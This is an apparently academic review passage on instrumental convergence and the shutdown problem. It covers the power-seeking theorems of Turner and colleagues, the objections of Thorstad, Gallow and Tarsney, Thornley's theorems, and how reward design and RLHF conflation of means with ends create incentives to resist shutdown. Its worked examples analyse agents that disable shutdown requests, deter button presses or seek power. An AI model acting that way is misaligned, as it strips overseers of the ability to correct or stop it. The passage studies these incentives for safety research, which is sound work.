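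Trained agents can learn to reach only what they discover during training. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with a reward that gives a fixed number of points for each kind of item the agent holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so reassigning the points among the items doesn't change that. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more, swapping the values of the key and the sword makes it leave. They expect Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, to be even more retargetable.

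This part of the paper is a semi-formal argument about algorithms, not an experiment. Turner and Tadepalli draw the general lesson that developers want algorithms that can learn whatever task the reward specifies, and that this flexibility makes an algorithm retargetable. In 2022, they thought reinforcement learning agents were harmless only because the agents could not yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown. They call the extension to advanced AI systems speculative because it assumes that different rewards would train different internal goals. It does not assume that a trained system pursues the reward itself, an idea Turner has questioned.

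### From a count to a prediction

We cannot tell from a statement about most of an orbit which member a designer has written. A designer who wants the agent to shut down can give D the highest reward, and the agent will then shut down, no matter how many other arrangements of the rewards would have kept it on.

Turner and colleagues recognise that their count gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although designers are more likely to write some reward functions than others. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to produce the incentive if we know nothing else about it, but that we do know designers try to specify good rewards. They add that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward function without harmful incentives.

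Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems cannot support the conclusions that people have drawn from them about catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve their goals across a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
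- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: such agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if successful, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such restraints. He thinks the theorems show at most that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

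This gap is smaller for an optimal agent, because its reward function already includes everything it values. If resisting shutdown is still optimal after the agent has counted the harm to others, it will resist. The theorems do not determine how much weight the reward gives to that harm, so that question remains open. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the weight on the people's region determined whether the agent burned their cells. The theorems are more relevant to Skalse's question, because avoiding shutdown is itself one of the goals he asks about, whether or not it leads to catastrophe.

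Thorstad also objects to counting permutations, because an agent acts on its own values and not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped he would rob her, but that does not mean he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour a crime, yet makes him hardly any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a system with a reasonable capacity to learn values from reasonable data might accept shutdown reliably, and not by luck.

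The best reply is that something selected Thorstad's values, and the theorems indicate how selective an AI system's training would have to be. If only six of 24 arrangements favour shutdown, training has to produce one of those six. Thorstad thinks language models' grasp of morality makes this easier. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when pursuing a goal over a long task.

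His third objection is that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-endings example, if we replaced D with ten separate shutdown states, an agent that maximises average reward would choose the hub in only 3 out of 13 arrangements.

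Thorstad poses a dilemma. If the theorems correctly predict what agents will do, designers can remove the danger by adding harmless states. If an intelligent agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

A defender of the theorems can accept the second conclusion and count only the differences that matter for plausible goals. People build AI systems to affect the outside world, and for goals of that kind, many differences between the outcomes of staying on matter, while differences between ways of counting sheep hardly do. The same adjustment dealt with the thousand versions of ending A that differed only in their dust. It preserves the conclusion about shutdown but makes it depend on an assumption about goals as well as on the structure of the environment.

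*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, derives the direction of an incentive from premises about an agent's persistence, without using a distribution over goals. It acknowledges that the direction alone isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, because the incentive may be too weak, as in the version of the corridor where requests are too rare to make the detour worthwhile.

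### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses explicit probabilities instead of a count. He imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out. He draws these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average, and asks what Sia is likely to choose. Unlike Turner and colleagues, he does not assume that one option leads to more endings than another.

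If Sia faces a single choice between two actions with different consequences, each is equally likely to be better. Biases appear only in more complicated decisions, where Gallow finds three.

- Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- Sia tends to preserve its present desires.
- Sia tends to choose actions that give it more choices later.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose Sia can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and Gallow's numbers come from a normal distribution. The value of the coin toss is the average of two independent numbers, so it is usually less extreme than a single number. The best of three options tends to have an extreme value, so the coin toss is best about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35%.

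Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that his results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

The biases can also conflict. An action that opens up more choices is the first step of more possible plans, but its consequences are harder to predict. Gallow writes that he has no idea which bias will be stronger in a particular decision. Other philosophers dispute the bias towards preserving desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. This objection is to a theory of rationality, so it does not affect the theorems on optimal policies, where one fixed reward function is used to score the whole future.

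The four-endings example involves no chance, so only the bias towards more choices applies. If the values of all four endings come from the same distribution, Sia enters the hub with probability 3/4, which matches the count of 18 out of 24. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues about this environment, though they differ in how much they assume about environments in general.

Gallow's critics can reply that convergence is about the steps that many plans share. Suppose there are 100 complete plans, each equally likely to be optimal, and 90 of them begin with building better tools. The agent is then 90% likely to begin by building tools, even though no single plan is favored. Whether most plans really do share a step like building tools or getting money depends on facts about the environment. Gallow leaves these out because, as he explained in an online discussion of his draft,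 he wanted to prove things about every decision, not about one scenario.

The assumption that the numbers are independent is also doubtful, because an agent that likes one outcome will probably like others that closely resemble it. Gallow agrees that critics should look at his distribution, but he asks them to say which one they would use instead.

### Three strengths of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes less about the distribution. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and has a utility for each final outcome. It need not maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney requires only that permuting the utilities between outcomes leaves their probability unchanged, that the distribution rules out no region of possible utility functions, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

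He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between a more powerful and a less powerful position. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets his requirements.

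Which strength applies depends on what "more powerful" means. Tarsney measures the power of a position by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about from it.

| The more powerful position offers | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | Absolute |
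| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to improve in every direction | Strict |

Survival usually gives more power in one of the first two senses. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, and if that has the same effects as being destroyed, survival keeps every lottery that destruction offers and adds others. The four-endings example is different because entering the hub rules out D. The hub offers more than shutdown only after we relabel D as one of the other endings, so Tarsney's general result guarantees only weak convergence. In this case, though, the agent is more likely to enter the hub.

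Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it true by definition that power is useful. Tarsney answers that his results still have consequences for behaviour. If a position leaves room to improve in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth does better in the first position, whereas an agent that wants only one outcome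 does better in the second.

| Agent's utilities | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

So the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal is partly true, but may not help much in predicting behaviour. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Most agents will therefore find such power attractive, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. The results predict much less in a world where many parties hold power and none can expect to dominate.

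The main weakness of this exception is that the agents in the model do not care how they achieve an outcome, while a real system might be averse to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so weak and strict convergence might still hold. But if designers succeed in making the aversion more likely through training, a random agent is no longer a good model of the system. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, though he notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

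## Which features of a reward function create the incentive

For a single reward function, the corridor example gives an exact condition for the incentive. Let p be the chance of a shutdown request on the way to the target, and suppose again that the agent cannot refuse. Going direct earns γ(1 − p), and pressing the button first earns γ², so the detour is optimal exactly when

γ > 1 − p.

With γ = 0.9, this gives the threshold of 0.1 found earlier. The size of the reward does not change the threshold. The distance to the target matters only because it affects p, which is usually higher on a longer walk. If each step carries a 2% chance of a request, an agent with γ = 0.9 presses the button only when the target is at least six steps away.

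The condition assumes that shutdown gives no reward, that reaching the target gives a reward only once, and that the reward does not depend on how the agent gets there. A different reward function can change any of these.

### Preferring one outcome is enough

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved a more general result that does not need a reward function at all. Thornley, a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, considers an agent with a shutdown button and three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Each option changes only the probability of a press, and a press shuts the agent down at once. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

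- Option Set Independence: its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present options by that.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: it may care whether someone presses the button, but it does not care whether it tried to influence this.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability from one prospect to another that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
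- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button. The proof relies mainly on Better Chances, because in the first case preventing the press moves probability from the outcome the agent likes less to the one it likes more.

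An agent that maximises expected discounted reward meets all six assumptions, provided its reward ignores the attempt itself. Let U be the agent's value if it is still on at the next step and P its value if it has shut down. If prevention lowers the chance of a press from g to f, the agent gains

γ(g − f)(U − P).

For any γ above 0, this is positive whenever U exceeds P, however small the difference. The agent leaves the button alone only if U and P are equal.

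Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be exactly indifferent between being shut down early and continuing to run. He imagines an agent that discovers facts, in either a short run that ends in an early shutdown or a long run that does not. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among short runs and among long runs. If each run yields zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, because the agent prefers some long runs to others. The agent can therefore be indifferent in at most six pairs, and it has a preference in at least 30.

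The second theorem also assumes Completeness, which means the agent can rank any two outcomes or count them as equal. Every agent that maximises a reward satisfies this, because the reward function assigns each outcome a number. As a remedy, Thornley proposes training agents that violate Completeness.

### Does a request change the preference?

These theorems seem to imply that agents will resist shutdown if they accomplish more by staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefers dropping it once told to. Thorstad therefore adds a stage to Thornley's decision problem, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before the agent chooses what to do about the button.

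The request could matter in two ways. People seldom interrupt a system without a reason, so the agent may take the request as evidence that carrying on risks a disaster. The request also makes touching the button a way to get around an instruction, which an agent that cares about people's wishes may mind even if it doesn't mind touching a button in general.

The corridor example can test the first of these. Suppose an accident may happen as the agent reaches the target, and the designers' reward function subtracts 20 if one does. People make requests half the time, as before. The table compares three agents, one of which treats requests as warnings.

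| The agent's reward and beliefs | Go direct and refuse | Press the button first | Go direct and accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents cost 20; their chance is 10% after a request and 0 otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Accidents cost 20; their chance is 2% with or without a request | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Accidents cost nothing | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The agent in the top row accepts requests and has a reason to keep the channel open, because pressing the button would leave it without the warning. Thornley's first theorem still holds for this agent. The request makes shutdown the better outcome, and an agent that prefers shutdown does not prevent it. Thorstad's argument undermines the step from the theorem to the prediction that agents will resist shutdown when people have good grounds for concern.

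But the result depends on the reward function. The agent in the bottom row believes the warning just as firmly, but its reward omits the accident, so the warning has no effect. The agent in the middle row cares about accidents but thinks the people making requests know no more than it does. Thorstad accepts that a defender of the theorems could assume that agents are badly confused about human preferences or don't care about them, but he asks for an argument that agents will be like this.

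His second point is weaker in the corridor, because the agent there reaches the button before anyone has made a request. Suppose the reward function ignores accidents but subtracts 2 for refusing a request. Refusing now earns 0 on average and accepting earns 0.45, so the agent obeys any request it gets. But pressing the button first still earns 0.81, with no penalty because the agent hasn't refused a request. A firm disposition to obey has the same effect here as wiring the request to the power supply, since either way the agent has a reason to press the button before a request can be made.

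To remove the detour as well, the reward would have to penalise preventing requests, but Thornley doubts that training can reliably make an agent averse to doing so. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy or get another agent to interfere. The aversion might also be too weak if the agent later finds an opportunity far larger than any it met in training. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but is not a threat to his life.

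Thorstad and Skalse are partly answering different questions. Thorstad asks whether agents would resist shutdown when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, and a reward that gives enough weight to human welfare would make resistance a bad choice there. Skalse also asks about ordinary cases, in which a person wants to stop the agent for a minor reason and continuing would cause nothing terrible. In those cases the request is weak evidence, and U stays above P.

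### What the reward depends on

When the reward depends on the state, the agent in the four-endings example enters the hub under three-quarters of the arrangements. That share changes if the reward can depend on something else.

Suppose a goal can assign any value to any sequence of actions, including actions that have no effect. At the hub, the agent has three actions, which lead to A, B and C. Suppose it also has three actions at D, all of which leave it at D. Each first move now begins three action sequences. Swapping the values of the two groups of sequences turns any goal that favours the hub into one that favours shutdown, so the share of goals that favour the hub falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

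The share of goals that favor avoiding shutdown is larger when goals depend on the sequence of states. Suppose A, B and C are no longer permanent, and the agent can choose any of the three at each of the five steps after it enters the hub. It can produce 3⁵ = 243 different sequences of states by entering the hub, but only one by shutting down.

| What the goal can depend on | Possibilities after the hub | Possibilities after shutdown | Share favouring the hub |
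|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of actions, over five steps | 243 | 243 | 1/2 |
| The state in which the agent settles | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| The sequence of states, over five steps | 243 | 1 | 243/244 |

Most of the goals in the top row are strange. Their rewards depend on which keys a switched-off machine would have pressed, and an agent pursuing one of them would seem to twitch at random. Letting the reward depend on actions does not by itself remove the incentive, because this larger class also includes every goal that depends only on states, and those goals keep whatever incentive they had.

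Designers usually work with a much narrower class of reward functions. They reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten in *Pac-Man* or touchdowns in a football game, rather than choosing a separate number for every state of the world. Suppose the reward depends on how much iron and coal the agent ends up with, and the designers choose only the weight given to each. Ending A has two units of iron, B has two of coal, C has one of each, and D has none.

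| Reward per unit of iron | Reward per unit of coal | Best ending | First move of a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | A, worth 4 | Hub |
| 1 | −2 | A, worth 2 | Hub |
| −1 | −2 | D, worth 0 | Shutdown |

In every row, swapping the two weights leaves the agent's first move unchanged. The counting argument in the orbit theorems fails here, because no rearrangement of two negative weights produces a reward that favours the hub. The first move depends on whether designers reward or penalise the agent for having things. People mostly build systems to produce something, so positive weights are more likely, and with positive weights this agent always enters the hub.

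The features a reward depends on can weaken or strengthen the statistical tendency. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is on or off, there are only two numbers to arrange, and half of the arrangements favour the hub. If the reward depends only on features of the outside world, the tendency is stronger when there are many shutdown states, such as the ten considered earlier, because those states all count as one.

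### Discounting

In the four-endings example, an exact formula connects the discount factor with the share of reward functions that favour the hub. Suppose again that all the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Write H and D for the rewards of the hub and of shutdown, and M for the highest of the three rewards at A, B and C. After rescaling both returns by the same factor, entering the hub is better when

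(1 − γ)H + γM > D.

The left side always lies between 0 and 1. Since D is uniform, the probability that D is smaller equals the average of the left side. H averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, so the share of reward functions that favour the hub is

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

This agrees with the shares given earlier for patient and nearly myopic agents, 3/4 and 1/2, and gives 72.5% for γ = 0.9.

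Thorstad describes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that similarly depends on how patient the agent is. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown no longer optimal, but only if γ is high enough. In the four-endings example, swapping a reward of 1 at D with a reward of 0.6 at A makes the hub better than D only if γ is above 0.6, assuming the hub itself gives no reward.

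Skalse lists as an open problem whether an agent that discounts more heavily is more corrigible. He notes that some people have the intuition that it is, and the corridor example partly supports this. If the agent cannot refuse requests and they come half the time, lowering the discount factor γ to 0.5 or below removes the agent's reason to press the button.

Heavier discounting can stop the agent from resisting only where resisting delays or reduces early reward. If the agent can refuse a request, refusing earns γ and accepting earns γ(1 − p), so it refuses at every discount factor above 0. The same is true if it can prevent the request without taking extra time.

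Making an agent less patient can even make it more likely to resist being paused. Suppose someone asks to pause an agent for a repair. If the agent carries on, it earns 1 now and nothing at the next step. If it accepts the pause, it earns nothing now and 2 at the next step, because it works better after the repair. With a discount factor of γ, it accepts only if 2γ > 1, so an agent refuses the pause if it is impatient enough that γ is below 1/2. The general answer to Skalse's question is therefore no.

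Even where impatience helps, it makes the agent less useful. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value, which rules out most work that takes planning. Thornley's third theorem generalizes this trade-off. An agent that will sacrifice some reward now for more later must, in some cases, also be willing to sacrifice reward now to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

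His example is again the agent that discovers facts. A reasonably patient agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Under exponential discounting, it will if γ is above about 0.495. The same agent will give up the 50 facts if this prevents a shutdown and lets it find the 101. Thornley thinks that training impatient agents has some promise, but only if people can ensure that resisting shutdown always loses the agent more than it gains. In the corridor, a detour of 20 steps instead of one would make resisting a net loss for an agent with γ = 0.9, unless the chance of a shutdown request were above 88%. The designers would also have to be sure that the agent could not find a shorter route.

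### Rewards and costs

Suppose an agent gets a reward of -1 for every step it stays on and 0 after shutdown. Shutdown is then its best outcome, and Thornley's first theorem predicts that it will try to get the shutdown button pressed. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) mentions a trained agent that behaved similarly. It deliberately died in a video game before reaching a level where points were harder to score at first.

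Many reward functions combine a penalty for each step with a bonus for finishing, to encourage the agent to finish quickly. With a penalty of 1 per step, a bonus of 5 for finishing and γ = 0.9, whether the agent has an incentive to stay on depends on how many steps it has left.

| Steps to the target | Value of carrying on | Value of shutdown | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.14 | 0 | Shutdown |
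| 4 | −0.16 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0 | Staying on |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0 | Staying on |

The same agent would welcome a shutdown at the start of a long task and resist one near the end, so whether this reward function leads it to seek or avoid shutdown depends on its state.

A negative reward has this effect only because shutdown earns 0. If we subtract 1 from the reward of every state, including the shutdown state, every course of action loses the same discounted total and the optimal policy stays the same. But designers often stop counting reward at shutdown, which sets its reward to 0 whether or not they intended to. Adding or subtracting a constant from the reward while the agent is on then changes its incentive to stay on.

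Penalties do not reliably remove the motive for gaining control, either. In a strategy game where the final score falls with every unit of resources left over, a player with a small stock can spend it and stop. But if an opponent can keep giving the player more resources, the player may do best to defeat them first and spend everything afterwards.

### Goals that can be finished

A goal creates no incentive to resist shutdown if the agent completes it before a shutdown could interfere. If the target in the corridor gives a single reward and a shutdown request can come only after the agent arrives, U and P are both 0 and the agent is indifferent to shutdown. If the target instead gives a reward of 1 at every step the agent stays there, U is 10 with γ = 0.9, and the agent still has a strong reason to avoid shutdown after it arrives.

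Limiting the total reward is not enough for this result. In the corridor, the agent can never earn more than 1, but the detour is still optimal because it raises the chance of success from 1/2 to certainty. Turner recounts a more extreme case that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined, in which an agent asked to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the Earth into computers to maximize its chance of finding a proof.

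Discounting limits how far such an agent goes. Suppose it has a 10% chance of failing to find a proof, and each additional computer halves that chance but takes one step to build. If the present chance of failure is ε, building another computer is worthwhile only if

γ(1 − ε/2) > 1 − ε.

The agent builds no computers with γ = 0.9, three with γ = 0.99, and six with γ = 0.999. If getting computers involved no delay or other disadvantage, it would never have a reason to stop. A bounded goal is therefore fairly safe when success is already nearly certain or when further effort requires the agent to give up something it values. Bostrom's paperclip agent has a different problem, which is that it can never be quite sure it has finished. This problem does not arise in a standard MDP, because the agent always knows the current state.

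### Sparse and dense rewards

Skalse has an intuition that only some preferences are "agentic", meaning that they give rise to convergent instrumental goals. He tentatively suggests that agentic preferences might be sparse reward functions, which are 0 almost everywhere. This seems plausible at first, because if an agent's only reward is distant, everything it does before then is a means to that reward.

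In the four-endings example, whether the reward is sparse or dense does not determine whether the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown. A reward of 1 at A and 0 elsewhere is sparse, and the agent avoids shutdown. Moving the 1 to D leaves the reward equally sparse, but the agent shuts down at once. If every state except D gives a reward of 1, the reward is dense, and entering the hub earns 9 while shutdown earns nothing. If D also gives 1, the reward is denser still, but both first moves earn 9, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

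A bonus for every step the agent stays on gives the strongest incentive. In the corridor, the detour delays an ordinary reward, but an agent with a survival bonus keeps earning it on the way to the button, so it loses nothing. It presses the button if there is any chance of a request and γ is above 0. By contrast, a single reward one step away creates no incentive if no request can arrive before the agent collects it.

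Sparsity also cannot be the right test of whether a reward function is "agentic". Designers often add small rewards for progress to a sparse reward so that an agent learns faster. If they use potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of states, they can make the reward dense without changing any optimal policy. An optimal agent takes the same actions to stay on under both reward functions, so a definition of "agentic" should treat them alike.

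A better candidate is the difference between U and P, weighed against the reward the agent gives up by resisting. It classifies all four cases above correctly. It also explains why sparse rewards often look agentic, since there is more time for a shutdown to happen before a distant reward. Unlike a count of rewarded states, it depends on the environment and the agent's position, so it can't be determined from the reward function alone.

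### Reward classes and the incentives they create

The table assumes that shutdown earns 0 unless the row says otherwise, and that γ is above 0 except in the last row.

| Reward | Incentive | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| One payment for reaching a target | Avoid shutdown until the target is reached | None if no request can come first, or if resisting costs more than it saves (in the corridor, γ < 1 − p) |
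| A payment for every step at a target | Avoid shutdown before and after arrival | Equal pay after shutdown removes the incentive once the agent has arrived |
| A bonus for every step the agent is on | Avoid shutdown at all times | Only a cost of resisting, or pay after shutdown |
| A cost for every step the agent is on | Seek shutdown | A large or near enough bonus for finishing reverses it |
| The same payment in every state, including shutdown | None | Any difference between being on and off |
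| A payment only in the shutdown state | Seek shutdown | A better reward elsewhere |
| Positive weights on resources | Stay on and gather them | Costs of gathering, or resources that come too late to matter |
| Negative weights on resources | Shut down, or get rid of them | Opponents or surroundings that keep adding more |
| A target, with a heavy penalty for accidents | Accept requests that work as warnings | Resist if the agent thinks requests carry no information |
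| A target, with a penalty only for refusing requests | Prevent requests in advance | A penalty that also covers every way of preventing them |
| Any value for any sequence of actions | Enter the hub or shut down, equally often | Ignoring actions that have no effect |
| Any reward that ignores the agent's own goal, with γ = 0 | None for the sake of later reward | Any weight on the future |

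## Whether reward learning produces such rewards

In reward learning, an algorithm fits a reward function to human data, so whether the agent has a reason to resist shutdown depends on what the algorithm infers. The usual methods can reward the agent for means as if they were ends. They can also fail to settle the parts of the reward function that determine whether the agent resists.

### Fitting a reward to human data

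Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations. An expert performs the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. This requires an assumption about how the expert plans. Some algorithms assume that the expert acts optimally, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain. Others assume a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often. Such an expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

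exp(c × (Q(s, a) − V(s))),

where Q and V are the values under an optimal policy and c measures how consistent the expert is.

Suppose an expert in the four-endings example goes through the hub to A, where the reward is 1 per step. If the algorithm assumes the expert is optimal, it cannot determine whether the reward at D is 0 or 0.85, because the hub is the better first move in both cases. Many demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert with c = 1 would distinguish the two, because this expert would enter the hub almost every time if the reward at D were 0, but only 61% of the time if it were 0.85.

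In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare two fragments of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. An algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, and developers then train an agent to maximise it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that RLHF learns a reward from people's judgments and then optimises it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain why someone acted as they did.

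The standard link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each fragment a score S, usually the sum of its rewards, and assumes that people prefer the first fragment to the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂)).

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The algorithm chooses the reward function that makes people's actual choices most probable. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still calls this model a standard assumption in RLHF.

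### Paying for means as if they were ends

People also consider where a fragment leaves the agent, which the summed-reward model omits. Suppose people want the agent to reach A, and they compare moving from the start to the hub with moving from the start to D. Neither fragment contains any reward, so the model predicts an even split. But nearly everyone who knows that the hub leads to A will choose the hub. If 95% of them do, a reward-learning algorithm that uses this model can fit their choices only by giving the hub a reward about 3 higher than D's.

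Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the ambiguity with an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them only for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them, it should look for healthier ice cream.

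They call the resulting error a conflation of reward and value. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V is the value of each state under an optimal policy, and β is the degree of conflation, above 0 and at most 1. They prove that the standard method can produce the extreme case. If the fragments are single steps from a shared starting state, the comparisons link all the states, and people judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, then the method learns V itself, up to a constant. With longer fragments it learns a mixture of reward and value.

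Experiments support the premise that people look ahead. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changes in the value of the agent's state help predict people's preferences, beyond what summed reward predicts. A model based on regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one, predicted people's choices better than a model based on summed reward.

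The harm depends on exactly how people look ahead. If their choices follow regret, an algorithm that assumes summed reward learns the advantage, Q − V, which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. Knox and colleagues study this case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). According to Marklund and colleagues, an exact copy of the advantage keeps the optimal policies, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in several environments. The best behaviour earns 0 under such a reward, so any repeatable step whose reward is mistakenly learned as slightly positive becomes attractive.

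### When a small mistake is enough

Rewarding the agent for being where people like to see it is sometimes harmless, and can even be a useful hint. Suppose the agent can wait at the hub, and the algorithm has learned each state's value as its reward. With γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1 per step at A, the learned reward is 10 at A and 9 at the hub. The agent still moves to A, because 10 per step is better than 9.

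The result changes if A gives its reward only once, when the agent arrives. The learned reward is then 1 at A and 0.9 at the hub. The agent never leaves the hub, because moving to A earns a reward of 1 once, while waiting earns 0.9 at every step.

A much smaller mistake has the same effect on a more patient agent. Let x be the mistaken reward for each step at the hub. An agent that moves on gets 1 at the next step and nothing afterwards. An agent that waits forever gets x at the next step and at every later one, which is worth x/(1 − γ) when measured from the next step. Waiting is better if

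x > 1 − γ.

With γ = 0.99, a mistaken reward of just over 0.01 per step is enough to make the agent hold on to the means forever instead of reaching the goal. At x = 0.011, holding on forever is worth 1.1 and reaching the goal is worth 1. Waiting for a while and then moving on is no better, because the agent faces the same choice at every step. For conflation, this means that a learned reward only has to mix in a little over 1% of the value, or about 0.1% with γ = 0.999.

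The mistake also gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid shutdown. Under the true reward, it would avoid shutdown only until it reached the goal, but under the learned reward it never finishes, so shutdown would always cut off further reward. If the means is something the agent can carry, such as money, it also keeps receiving reward on the way to the button that disables shutdown requests. It is then in the same position as an agent that gets a bonus for every step it stays on. Such an agent presses the button if there is any chance of a shutdown request.

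Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Their environment has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In the common state, the agent can try to reach the instrumental goal, but it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. Once there, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

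The best policy always moves on, while the worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1. They prove that, for any fixed degree of conflation, the learned reward leads to the worst policy once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Applying their conditions to particular numbers shows that little conflation is needed.

| Reward at the terminal goal (M) | Average wait in the common state | Degree of conflation above which the agent stays at the means |
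|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 steps | 12.6% |
| 20 | 100 steps | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 0.2% |

If the algorithm has learned V itself and ε is small, the agent gets stuck even when M is only slightly above 1.

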